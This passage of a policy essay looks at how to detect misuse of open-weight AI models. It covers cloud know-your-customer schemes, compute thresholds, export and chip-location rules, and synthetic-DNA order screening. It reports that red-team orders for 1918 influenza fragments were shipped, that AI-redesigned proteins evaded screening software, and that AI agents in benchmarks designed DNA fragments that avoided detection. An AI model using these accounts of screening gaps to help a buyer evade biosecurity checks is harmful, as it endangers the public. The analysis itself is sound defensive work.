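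Usage records can help distinguish training from inference. In a large training run, thousands of chips work together for weeks and exchange results after every round of adjustments to the weights. Traffic between the machines is therefore heavy and regular, while little data enters or leaves the building. Chips that serve a finished model to the public work in small groups that hardly need to communicate with each other. Their load rises and falls with demand, and they receive questions and send answers all day. Lennart Heim, Tim Fist and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that cloud companies already hold most of the information needed to tell the two apart, and to estimate how much computing a job has used, without reading the customer's data.

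Telling training from inference, which is running a finished model, has become harder. Developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt tasks many times and reinforcing whatever worked, and generating those attempts is itself inference. According to SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3*, a technical profile of the two models, Z.ai's system for this pairs one program that trains the model with another that runs it. All of GLM-5.3's gains in hacking ability came from this later stage of training, so the work that made the model more dangerous would have looked partly like ordinary serving. Inference can also look like training, because AI agents that work around the clock don't produce the daily rise and fall in demand that human users do.

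Identifying the model a customer runs would not reveal the customer's purpose. If someone rents eight chips and loads about 756 gigabytes of data onto them, the size of GLM-5.3's files, the cloud company can make a good guess at the model, but a hospital and an extortionist using it would look the same. The company owns the machines and could in principle inspect them, but many customers rent privately to avoid that, and some newer chips can encrypt their memory so that the machine's owner can't read it.

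### How much memory a copy needs

A model has to fit in the chips' memory to run at a useful speed. The calculation is short:

memory needed = parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory

Sources disagree even on the number of parameters in GLM-5.3. SemiAnalysis counted 753.3 billion in the published files of GLM-5.2, which has the same structure, but cites 744 billion as Z.ai's headline figure for this family of models. *GLM-5.2*, a guide from the makers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, gives 743 billion.

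The difference is almost exactly one layer of the network. Most of each layer consists of 257 blocks called experts. An expert normally contains three tables of 6,144 by 2,048 numbers, or about 37.7 million parameters, so 257 experts contain about 9.7 billion. The files include one extra layer that predicts upcoming words to speed up writing, and the headline figure very probably omits it. Subtracting that layer from 753.3 billion leaves 743.6 billion. Hugging Face can show a count of about 370 billion beside a compressed copy because of how the site counts packed numbers. The cloud company Vultr gives a figure of 320 billion, which is the size of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash.

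The model uses only about 40 billion of its parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word), but all of them have to be in memory because different tokens need different experts. The total number of parameters therefore determines how much memory the user must pay for, while the 40 billion determines how much calculation each token takes.

At one byte per parameter, 744 billion parameters fill 744 GB. The files are slightly larger, at about 756 GB according to JANGQ-AI's *GLM-5.3-FP8*, because they include the extra layer and store some parts at two bytes per parameter. Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 GB of memory, so eight of them have 1,128 GB, enough to hold the model with about 370 GB to spare. A standard server has eight chips, and vLLM lists one such server as the default set-up for GLM-5.2.

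Most of the spare room goes to working memory, where the model stores intermediate results for each token so that it needn't process earlier text again. GPUStack's *GLM-5.3-W4A8*, which describes a compressed copy that anyone can download, reports space for about 608,000 tokens when the one-byte version runs on eight 141 GB chips. That is enough for six agents to each refer to 100,000 tokens of instructions, files and earlier steps.

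Compression halves the hardware needed. GPUStack stored most of the parameters in half a byte each, which shrank the files to about 400 GB. Four H200s have 564 GB of memory between them, so half a server is enough. The compressed copy answered 90.3 percent of graduate-level science questions correctly, against 89.7 percent for the one-byte version, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, those questions have short answers, and GPUStack did not test whether small errors accumulate over a long task such as a break-in.

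A user with all eight chips can instead use the memory that compression frees as working memory. Compression frees about 300 GB across the server, enough for 649,000 more tokens at roughly half a megabyte each. The server could then run about twelve agents of the same size instead of six.

A small model needs much less memory. Eight billion parameters at half a byte each take up 4 GB, and a typical model of this size needs about 1 GB more to work with 8,000 tokens. An ordinary laptop with 16 GB of memory can run it, and no seller would have reason to notice the purchase.

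### What a copy costs to run

Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing* lists an H200 at $5.40 an hour. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the market price at $6.88 on 28 November, up almost 15 percent in a week. The rental costs below use both figures.

| Copy | Size of the weights | Hardware | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3, two bytes per parameter | 1.5 TB | 16 H200s | $86–110 |
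| GLM-5.3, one byte | 756 GB | 8 H200s | $43–55 |
| GLM-5.3, compressed | 400 GB | 4 H200s | $22–28 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, half a byte | About 160 GB | 2 H200s | $11–14 |
| An 8-billion-parameter model, half a byte | 4 GB | A laptop | None |

Customers who accept interruptions can pay far less, since Nebius offers spare H200s from $0.79 an hour.

In its simulated break-ins, AISI let each model use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. At the developers' advertised prices, an attempt that used all of them cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Those prices are for hosted models, where many customers share each server. At Nebius' price, $46 would rent a private server for about an hour.

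One attempt would probably take longer than that. GPUStack measured a reading speed of 3,675 tokens a second for the one-byte version on eight H20s, a slower Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. Reading 100 million tokens at that speed would take seven and a half hours and cost about $330 at the H200 rental price. The true figure should be well below this because H200s read faster and working memory saves the model from rereading most of the text, although writing would add some time. A private attack run therefore costs between tens of dollars and a few hundred. Lee spent about $1,000 on each working Firefox attack, enough to rent the server for 23 hours.

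Running a model privately therefore costs more than sharing a hosted copy, but not enough to stop anyone with a serious purpose. More importantly for detection, a day's rental of one standard server is among the most common orders a cloud company receives, so it is unlikely to stand out.

### Which users a purchase check could notice

Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse an open-weight model into four groups. Ordinary users rely on tools and altered models that others have made. Skilled developers can modify a model on a single server, and professional teams can retrain it fully. Well-resourced actors have money, data and computing power comparable to a model developer's. By the arithmetic above, people in the first two groups need at most eight chips, and often only a laptop.

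Saxe predicts that criminals will serve models to many customers. Such services may not be easier to notice than smaller operations, because one server can handle many customers. GPUStack ran 256 short requests at once on a server with eight chips, and each received about eight tokens a second, which is roughly as fast as people read. Since customers don't all send requests at the same moment, a criminal chat service with thousands of subscribers might need only one such server.

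Long-running agents need much more hardware because of their working memory. A thousand agents with 100,000 tokens each would need space for 100 million tokens. At 1.26 million tokens per server, that takes 80 servers, or 640 chips, even with the compressed version. Renting them would cost about $2.5 million a month. A cloud company would want to know about a new customer who ordered this much.

Training a large model needs more again. Suppose that each H200 performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40 percent of its peak for this kind of work. A developer who wanted to complete 10^25 operations in 90 days would need:

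10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 7.8 million seconds) ≈ 3,200 chips

Checks on purchases could therefore reveal people who train large models or run hundreds of agents, but they would give no particular reason to look at one person running one copy. The actors who need the most chips are often the least dependent on cloud companies, because a government can buy its own hardware and house it in its own building.

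### Why training thresholds miss inference

Most existing and proposed rules apply above a threshold of computing power and were designed mainly for training. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to carry systemic risk, and its developer has extra duties. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations.

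Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. With 40 billion active parameters, one of AISI's 100-million-token attack runs requires:

2 × 40 billion × 100 million = 8 × 10^18 operations

Reaching 10^25 operations would take more than a million such runs, or about a century on an eight-chip server working at the rate assumed above. In any case, the operations wouldn't count towards either threshold, because both measure the computing used to make a model, and someone who downloads GLM-5.3 hasn't made one. Lowering the thresholds wouldn't solve this, because one low enough to include a week's use of a single server would also include a very large number of ordinary businesses.

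Export rules use another measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800. An H20 scores about 2,400 because its processor is much slower, but the version that GPUStack tested has the same 141 GB of memory. Eight H20s therefore have 15 percent of the TPP of eight H200s but can hold the same model. Limiting speed is a reasonable way to restrict training, which is mostly calculation, but speed is a poor guide to who can run a large open-weight model, because running one first requires enough memory to hold it.

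### Know-your-customer proposals

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim made the first detailed case for checking cloud customers in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They borrowed the idea from banking. Cloud companies would verify the identity of customers who used more than a certain amount of computing power, keep records and report high-risk customers to the US government. The government would adjust the threshold so that it covered only the most advanced AI development.

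They preferred controls on rentals to controls on chip sales alone because rental controls are more precise. A cloud company can limit how much computing power a customer gets and can end access at any time, whereas nobody can switch off a chip that has been exported. This argument applies to inference as well as training, but they designed their threshold to find people building new models, and it would exempt nearly everyone who runs an existing one.

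*Governing Through the Cloud*, by Heim and colleagues, proposed a larger role for cloud companies, which would secure the systems they host, keep records, verify what customers are doing and act against those who break the rules. Verification could help detect misuse of open-weight models if a customer's stated use of the chips differed from the actual use. For example, it could expose a customer who ordered hundreds of chips to render films but used them to serve a language model. But a customer who truthfully said he wanted to run GLM-5.3 would pass, even if he planned to misuse it.

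In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to identify every foreign customer, recording details such as name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. The companies would also have had to report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that could assist malicious hacking.

The first duty would have been more useful against open-weight misuse because it covered rentals of any size. A foreign customer renting eight chips for a day would have left a verified name. That record might never have attracted attention by itself, but an investigator who traced an attack to the server could have used it. The second duty, which received more notice from people concerned with AI, would not have applied to inference. Neither duty would have covered American customers once the cloud company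 had established that they were American.

The department had not issued a final rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 order on which the reporting duty rested. Little seems to have replaced it. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports that the Cloud Security Act, a June 2026 bill introduced by a Democratic and a Republican congressman, would allow cloud companies to report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department voluntarily. One of its sponsors, Josh Gottheimer, said that companies needed legal clarity before they could do so, which suggests that the US is some way from requiring such reports.

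### Rules on remote access

The strictest American rule now in force concerns China. Since 19 November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required a licence for advanced chips that will go into certain data centres abroad. The bureau says it wants to prevent companies from getting around restrictions on chip shipments by renting chips in third countries (BIS 2026).

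Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that share work as a single system count as one. Data centres that already provided this much before the rule have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned users.

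Twelve million TPP is equivalent to about 758 H200s. The table compares this with the users described earlier.

| Use | H200s | Share of the 12 million TPP threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One compressed copy of GLM-5.3 | 4 | 0.5% |
| One copy at one byte per parameter | 8 | 1% |
| A thousand long-running agents, compressed copies | 640 | 84% |
| Training with 10^25 operations in 90 days | 3,200 | 420% |

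Even the computing power for the thousand agents falls below the threshold, and 640 H20 chips would reach only 13 percent of it. The rule also depends on where a customer has its headquarters, so it doesn't cover a criminal in Europe who rents a server from a European company, however much computing power they rent.

The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have allowed even larger exports, up to 26.9 million TPP a year to a single recipient, on the ground that such amounts did not present significant national security risks (Faegre Drinker, 2025). That is about 1,700 H200s, enough for more than 200 private copies of GLM-5.3. The Commerce Department never enforced the rule and has now rescinded most of it. The limit made sense when the worry was that a rival state would train its own frontier model, but less so when that state's companies publish such models for everyone.

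The November rule may still affect open-weight misuse indirectly, by slowing the developers. EconoTimes reported that Z.ai had been expected to release GLM-5.5 in November but might not do so until 2027 because of American limits on computing power. A delay would give defenders more time before the next model appears, but it would not help them find people who are using GLM-5.3.

The EU regulates AI mainly through the companies that develop and deploy it, and its AI Act does not require cloud companies to identify the people who rent chips from them. China comes closer to a general identity rule. Its Cybersecurity Law, though not written for AI misuse, requires real-name registration for many network services, and the large Chinese cloud companies verify customers before serving them. Chinese police may therefore be able to identify who rented a server more easily than American or European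 police can, but investigators abroad would need the Chinese police to cooperate.

### Checking where chips are

A location check is meant to show whether a chip is still where its buyer said it would be. The usual proposal relies on the fact that signals take time to travel. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds gives:

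maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × 10 milliseconds ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

Equipment along the route adds delay, so the chip may be much nearer than the maximum distance implied by the delay. It can't be much farther away unless someone has copied its key. Using several servers in different places can narrow the area where the chip could be.

American legislators introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require some form of location verification on exported AI chips, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended exploring the idea two months later. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location verification software that customers could choose to install. The Chinese government has been hostile to the idea. In July 2025 it summoned Nvidia to explain alleged tracking and remote shut-off functions in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied having built them. The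 EU's AI Act has no rule on the location of chips.

Location checks would help most against smuggling. EconoTimes reported in November 2026 that documents filed in China connected a site in Shanghai with a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which had served as security for a $14 million loan. A working location check might have flagged the rack sooner. Such checks would do little against misuse of an open-weight model, because most misusers don't need to move chips across a border. If someone rented a chip in a Frankfurt data centre and used it for something illegal, the check would correctly show that the chip was in Frankfurt but would not detect the misuse.

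### Objections and replies

A customer who dislikes identity checks can go to a provider in a country that doesn't require them. Egan and Heim acknowledged this and called for governments to align their schemes. Heim and colleagues considered an international agreement essential to making such schemes work. Until there is one, the US can also regulate the chips themselves, because American companies design most of the advanced ones. Morrison Foerster explains that the November rule covers later transfers abroad and changes in how a data centre uses its chips, even if the current owner had no part in the original sale. The rule also covers American chips built into foreign equipment.

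This reply is strong for large data centres, which depend on a steady supply of new American chips. Within days of the rule, Nvidia had asked its manufacturing partners to hold server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, according to EconoTimes. The reply is weaker for single servers, which are hard to track between owners. Users also don't strictly need American chips, since SemiAnalysis lists software for running GLM-5.2 on Huawei's Ascend processors.

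Resale causes a similar difficulty inside a country. A cloud company may rent a thousand chips to a reseller that rents them out again eight at a time, so the company with the best measurements of how the chips are used doesn't know who is using them. The Commerce proposal of 2024 addressed this by making American cloud companies responsible for identity checks at their foreign resellers. That seems right in principle, and banks have worked under comparable duties for years. It would depend on small resellers doing the checks properly, though they have few staff and a strong interest in making the sale.

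Chips already sold are harder to deal with. As they wear out and become outdated, the stock outside any scheme loses value for training, because each generation of models has required more computing power than the last. But inference at a given level of capability has been requiring less. AISI and CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched private models only a few months older, and it runs on H200s, which Nvidia announced in 2023. Compressing the model halves the number of chips needed. An eight-chip server bought second-hand for a few hundred thousand dollars could remain useful to an attacker for years, with better models downloaded onto it as they appear. At full load it draws about 10 kilowatts, too little to stand out on a commercial electricity bill.

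Checks also burden honest customers, who are nearly all of those checked. Egan and Heim tried to limit the burden with a high threshold, but a high threshold lets inference through. For open-weight misuse, the first half of the 2024 proposal is probably a better compromise. It calls for a basic identity record for every rental, with closer questions only for large orders. Cloud companies already collect most of these details for billing, so the extra work is mainly verifying them. The loss of privacy is a more serious problem. A journalist or dissident may have good reasons for renting a server anonymously, and a database of everyone who rents a chip would be valuable to a thief or a repressive government. Requiring a court order before investigators can see a customer's record would reduce the danger. The records would still be useful, because their main purpose is to identify who rented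 a server that is already under suspicion.

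## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Someone who plans a biological attack with a local copy of an open-weight model may leave no record that an AI company can read and rent too little computing power for a cloud company to notice. But to carry out the plan, they have to obtain a pathogen or toxin and work with it in a laboratory, and the companies that sell the materials know what their customers ordered and who those customers claimed to be.

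The most informative of these purchases is synthetic DNA. DNA is a chain of four chemical units called bases, and their order, or sequence, carries the instructions for making proteins. A laboratory that needs a gene can send its sequence to a supplier, which makes the DNA chemically and ships it. Researchers use such DNA to develop vaccines, diagnostic tests and gene therapies. A skilled laboratory can also use it to rebuild some viruses, because viral genomes are short. The genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 has about 30,000 bases.

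*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) was written by staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio and published by the American think tank IFP. It compares DNA with more than 200 other points at which someone might interrupt a biological attack, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and ranks DNA first. Almost every way of engineering a pathogen that could cause a pandemic requires synthetic DNA, and long, accurate pieces are hard to make at home. A sequence also gives some indication of what it is for, while a terrorist's order for pipettes looks the same as a student's. Sentinel Bio funds screening projects, so it has a stake in this ranking, but the argument about sequences is especially hard to dispute.

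A DNA supplier can apply the same check whether the customer planned the work with Claude, GLM-5.3 or a textbook. This is useful because many specialised biological models are also open. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites an assessment of 57 leading biological AI tools in which 61.5 percent of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

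Published experiments suggest that AI has so far helped more with planning than with laboratory work. Chan and colleagues describe a trial in which 153 people, most of them new to the tasks, attempted parts of the process of making a virus. Those with access to AI models from mid-2025 were not significantly more likely to complete the tasks, though they got somewhat further. In a separate study of biological problems solved on a computer, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The trial's result is already dated because anyone can now download GLM-5.2, which is more capable than the models the participants had, but even a much better model can't supply the DNA.

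### How a supplier screens an order

DNA synthesis screening means checking orders of custom DNA, and the people placing them, for signs of danger. It usually begins with a know-your-customer check, which includes confirming that the customer's institution exists and plausibly does the kind of research the order implies. Staff may look up the customer's publications and employer, and check sanctions lists.

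Checking customers is the expensive part of screening. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer and an AI-assisted check cost $1.18, with accuracy at least as good. A typical gene order costs $70 to $210, so a human check could cost 7 to 20 percent of the price of a new customer's first order, compared with less than 2 percent for an AI-assisted check. That difference would matter to a supplier with thin margins.

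Next, software compares the ordered sequence with a database of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that the software compares both the DNA and the protein it encodes, since different DNA can encode the same protein. A match doesn't always mean danger, because harmful organisms share many genes with harmless relatives. Under the American rules of 2024, summarised by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a sequence was of concern if its closest match belonged to a regulated pathogen or toxin, unless an unregulated organism had an identical sequence.

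Suppliers have had to decide for themselves which sequences belong in the screening database. IFP reports that no government has issued a sufficiently detailed standard, although the industry has been asking for one for nearly two decades. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, a voluntary group of suppliers, software makers and scientists, has sorted more than 1.1 million sequences by risk to fill the gap.

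When the software flags an order, a biologist reviews the match alongside the customer check. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus. American guidance has advised suppliers to contact the biosafety officer at the customer's institution, who can confirm that the research exists and that the institution has approved it. The supplier then ships the order or refuses it.

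Finally, the supplier keeps a record of its orders and reports any that it could not explain. The record partly replaces the log that an AI developer would have had. If a suspicious pathogen appears later, investigators can search old orders for matching sequences and find out who bought them, even if the orders raised no suspicion at the time. A report can also lead police to a buyer before he tries another supplier.

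### Tests of the whole process

IFP says that nobody is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon. There are no known attacks from which to estimate what share of dangerous orders screening catches, so the evidence comes from deliberate tests of the system.

In the best-known test of this screening, Kevin Esvelt's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, asked 38 suppliers for pieces of DNA from the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people. Esvelt (2024), in *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*, told a US Senate committee that 36 of the suppliers shipped their orders. The buyer had no ties to influenza research and claimed to work for an organisation that did no laboratory experiments, so checks on the customer, as well as on the sequence, should have raised questions.

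For *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*, Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026) designed DNA orders that any supplier following the American guidance of the time would have detected. Of the 36 suppliers that shipped, only one asked for evidence that a third party had authorised the work. It asked because it had detected DNA for the toxin ricin, which the group had included in some orders. It sent the influenza pieces without comment.

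Several members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), a group of suppliers that screen voluntarily, told the researchers that they had recognised the sequences but shipped them because each piece was legal and harmless by itself. Some added that if they held up such orders to ask questions, customers would go to a less careful competitor. Edison and colleagues accept that their design could not distinguish suppliers that missed the sequences from suppliers that noticed and did nothing. The test therefore shows that the screening process as a whole failed, but not how often the software did.

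The group later placed orders with eight American suppliers outside the IGSC, and all eight shipped them. The police had been due to discuss the first results with these suppliers several weeks earlier.

The purchases took place before July 2024, so they predate the newer American rules, and none were from Chinese suppliers. Edison and colleagues acknowledge that making an infectious virus from DNA is harder than buying the DNA, and that the 1918 strain would probably not cause a pandemic today because people have some immunity from related strains. None of this excuses the shipments, since a supplier could not have known that the buyer was harmless. IFP adds that three unpublished studies, including one that its authors worked on, also found screening across the industry too weak to stop a determined buyer.

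### Tests against AI-designed sequences

Comparing sequences works only if a dangerous order resembles something in the database. Protein-design models can propose proteins that differ considerably from natural ones but might still function the same way. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), a Microsoft-led study published in *Science*, examined whether such proteins would evade the screening software.

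Particle.news' *AI-Designed Sequences Expose Screening Weaknesses as Stanford Validates Bacteriophage Genomes* reports that researchers used openly available tools to generate more than 76,000 altered versions of 72 dangerous proteins. They ran the corresponding DNA sequences through screening systems from four providers, and thousands passed undetected. The team informed the industry confidentially, and some software makers patched or rebuilt their systems. Detection then rose to about 97 percent of the versions judged most likely to work.

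The researchers made none of the proteins, so "likely to work" was a computer's prediction. IFP reports that when scientists made a few harmless proteins redesigned in a similar way, the proteins did not reliably keep their function. The danger from the 3 percent that screening missed may therefore be smaller than it appears. It may also grow as design tools improve, since the study used tools from around 2023.

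The 97 percent figure applies to altered proteins. Whole viruses are probably easier to recognise because they tolerate less change. Edison and colleagues note that when researchers used AI to generate working genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, the genomes remained at least 93 percent similar to natural sequences. Similarity-based screening is therefore likely to remain effective longest against the pathogens that could spread by themselves, which could also do the most harm.

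Nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, but suppliers can update their screening software within weeks of a weakness being found, and the update works against every copy of the model. In the longer term, suppliers could screen sequences by their predicted function instead of their similarity to known dangerous sequences. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes starting with toxins, the most manageable case, then moving on to more complex functions of pathogens.

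In later tests, AI agents did the work. Chan and colleagues describe ABC-Bench, a set of tasks that included designing DNA fragments, avoiding detection by screening software and writing instructions for laboratory robots. Every agent tested did better than the median human expert. In three follow-up experiments, a robot following instructions written by an OpenAI model assembled DNA correctly. RAND's *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide* (2026) tested eight models on designing DNA segments, operating a machine that makes DNA and writing laboratory procedures. Performance varied, but all eight designed biologically coherent segments in at least some attempts.

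These tests measured separate steps, and success at each of them is still some way from a finished pathogen. But they weaken screening's unstated assumption that people able to disguise an order are rare and well trained. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, a Sentinel Bio update written five months after the IFP report, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) say that AI agents may make many current screening procedures inadequate unless they are patched further. They add that they would give screening a lower priority if it became less robust than they had hoped. Sentinel Bio is a funder that has promoted screening for years, so it has little reason to exaggerate this problem.

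### Coverage and sensitivity

A screening system can be excellent and still protect very little if few suppliers use it. Coverage is the share of the market that screens, while sensitivity is the share of dangerous orders that a screening supplier catches. For a buyer who picks a supplier at random:

chance of being caught = coverage × sensitivity

If suppliers with 80 percent of the market screen orders, and their screening catches 97 percent of dangerous ones (its sensitivity), a buyer who picks a supplier at random has a 0.80 × 0.97, or about 78 percent, chance of being caught. Screening can't catch a buyer who seeks out and finds a supplier that doesn't screen, however good other suppliers' software is. The table also includes a buyer who finds such a supplier half the time and otherwise picks at random, with sensitivity still at 97 percent.

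| Share of the market that screens | Buyer picks at random | Buyer finds an unscreened supplier half the time | Buyer always finds one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 29% | 15% | 0% |
| 50% | 49% | 24% | 0% |
| 80% | 78% | 39% | 0% |
| 100% | 97% | 97% | 97% |

With 80 percent of the market covered, perfecting the software would raise the chance of catching a buyer who picks a supplier at random only from 78 to 80 percent. Extending the existing software to another tenth of the market would raise it to 87 percent. Getting more suppliers to screen would therefore help more at present than improving detection, and IFP also argues that people should work on this first.

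The 97 percent is a generous estimate for the whole process. It is the share that patched software flagged in one study, and the influenza purchases showed that a supplier may recognise a sequence and still ship it. If suppliers acted on only half of their flags, the 78 percent would fall to 39 percent.

IFP's target for 2030 is that more than 80 percent of companies screen orders, which is different from screening 80 percent of sales. The difference matters because small suppliers are much more important to security than their sales suggest. Suppose a market has 200 suppliers and the 20 largest make 80 percent of sales. If only those 20 screened, a buyer who picked a company at random would have a 10 percent chance of picking one that screens.

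The number of DNA suppliers and the share that screen orders are both uncertain. IFP counts roughly 200 companies that make gene-length DNA. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites a map of more than 700 known DNA suppliers of all kinds. An outsider can identify screening at only a small fraction of them, but some of the others may screen without advertising it, so that fraction is not an estimate of screening coverage.

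Refusing an order is also much less useful if the buyer can simply try again. With a 78 percent chance of being caught each time, someone who placed five orders at random would have a 72 percent chance of getting at least one of them. Reports to the police change this. Suppose that each caught order gives the police a 50 percent chance of stopping the buyer, who otherwise keeps trying:

chance of eventual success = 0.224 ÷ (1 − 0.776 × 0.5) ≈ 37 percent

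If the police stop nine in ten reported buyers, the chance falls to about 24 percent. It can't fall below 22 percent, the chance that the first order gets through.

IFP's own model follows a buyer through similar steps and adds deterrence, meaning that some people won't order if they think doing so might lead to an investigation. In the model, raising coverage from 10 to 20 percent brings little benefit, but the benefit grows rapidly once coverage passes 50 to 60 percent. IFP argues that 80 percent would be enough if buyers could not tell which suppliers screen. It compares this to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities where LoJack was introduced, although fewer than 2 percent of cars had it.

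The comparison with car theft supports the value of uncertainty about screening, but the effect would probably be weaker for DNA orders. A professional car thief steals many cars and will sooner or later take one with a transmitter, whereas a buyer of dangerous DNA may need to succeed only once. Suppliers also advertise their screening to responsible customers, while car owners had no reason to advertise their transmitters. Uncertainty is therefore useful alongside wide screening coverage but can't adequately replace it.

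Voluntary screening is unlikely to provide that coverage, because the supplier pays for each check and others get most of the benefit. A rule requiring screening removes the advantage of skipping it. The influenza test suggests that the rule should also require suppliers to act on what they find and should let outsiders test whether they do.

### What the law requires

The first American rules with any force came in April 2024, when the White House issued its Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. (Nucleic acids are DNA and the closely related RNA.) Researchers with federal life-science funding had to buy from suppliers that followed the framework. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024), those suppliers had to check sequences and the buyers of DNA-making machines, keep records, report suspicious orders, protect their computer systems, and state that they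 complied, either on a public website or to the customer and the funding agency. The weakness was that the main evidence of a supplier's screening was its own statement.

On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a US health department web page. The replacement, NSTM-6, appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes its main requirements. Recipients of federal life-science money must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must verify its customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology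 (NIST) has verified, report flagged orders, and keep records for at least eight years.

NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test suppliers with trial orders, which corrects the main fault of the 2024 framework. Screening systems will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from more for up to five years. However, the duties take effect in stages and will not all be in force until October 2027, so the policy's main effect on suppliers so far has been to give them future requirements to prepare for.

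The policy's larger limitation is that it works through federal funding. Private laboratories, companies and individuals don't have to buy from a certified supplier, and NTI points out that nothing requires a supplier to screen its private customers. The buyer in the influenza test had no federal grant, and someone like him could still order from a supplier outside the scheme after October 2027 without either breaking this rule.

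NSTM-6 may also reduce some of the uncertainty that IFP wants to preserve. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research organisations, explains that the health department will publish a list of certified suppliers. Honest laboratories need the list to know where they may buy, but it also narrows the search for anyone who wants to avoid screening. Some uncertainty would remain, because an unlisted supplier might still screen. A rule covering every supplier would largely solve the problem, because the list would no longer separate those that screen from those that don't.

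In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("The US issues new rules on synthetic DNA"), Wang (2026) relayed responses to the policy from interviews with *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Esvelt welcomed the policy but thought it still left too many short pieces of DNA unscreened.

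Two bills in Congress would go further. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* on 29 January. It would direct the Commerce Department to write binding rules. PolicyRisk's summary of the bill lists mandatory screening, identity checks, audits and civil penalties of up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations. The other bill, H.R. 10197, is in the House. NTI wants Congress to merge the two and pass the result early in its next term, which begins in January 2027. Sponsors would then have to reintroduce the text, because bills lapse when a Congress ends.

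The proposal has broad support. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that in June scientists, technologists and former White House officials called for mandatory screening and record-keeping. Some IGSC members also signed the letter, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). Companies that already pay for screening have a commercial reason to want their competitors to pay too, but this interest coincides with the public's.

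Rules elsewhere are at different stages:

- The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* advises suppliers and customers but does not bind them. IFP reports that the government named mandatory screening a priority in 2025.
- The European Commission included screening in its proposed Biotech Act, an otherwise largely deregulatory measure. The proposal binds suppliers only after the European Parliament and the member governments adopt it.
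- France already regulates some pieces of DNA from listed pathogens. Edison and colleagues describe it as the only country that does.
- New Zealand's government has introduced legislation on screening.
- China has about a third of the world's gene-length suppliers, more than any other country. IFP says that leading Chinese suppliers have taken significant steps but that further progress will need sustained engagement between governments and industry. The French exception implies that Chinese law, too, leaves pieces of dangerous sequences uncovered.

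Some evidence from France suggests that a legal duty to screen orders leads more suppliers to do so. Edison and colleagues report that after officials publicised the French rule in 2024, markedly more suppliers serving French researchers adopted screening tools, including suppliers that had earlier declined free ones. They give no figures, and other pressures were growing at the time, but the change occurred only among companies the rule affected.

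National rules can also reach foreign suppliers through their customers. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that American requirements for market access may spread screening to other countries through economic incentives instead of diplomacy. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. This should work well on exporters, but it gives no incentive to suppliers that sell only in their own country, and a buyer who wants to avoid screening can look for one.

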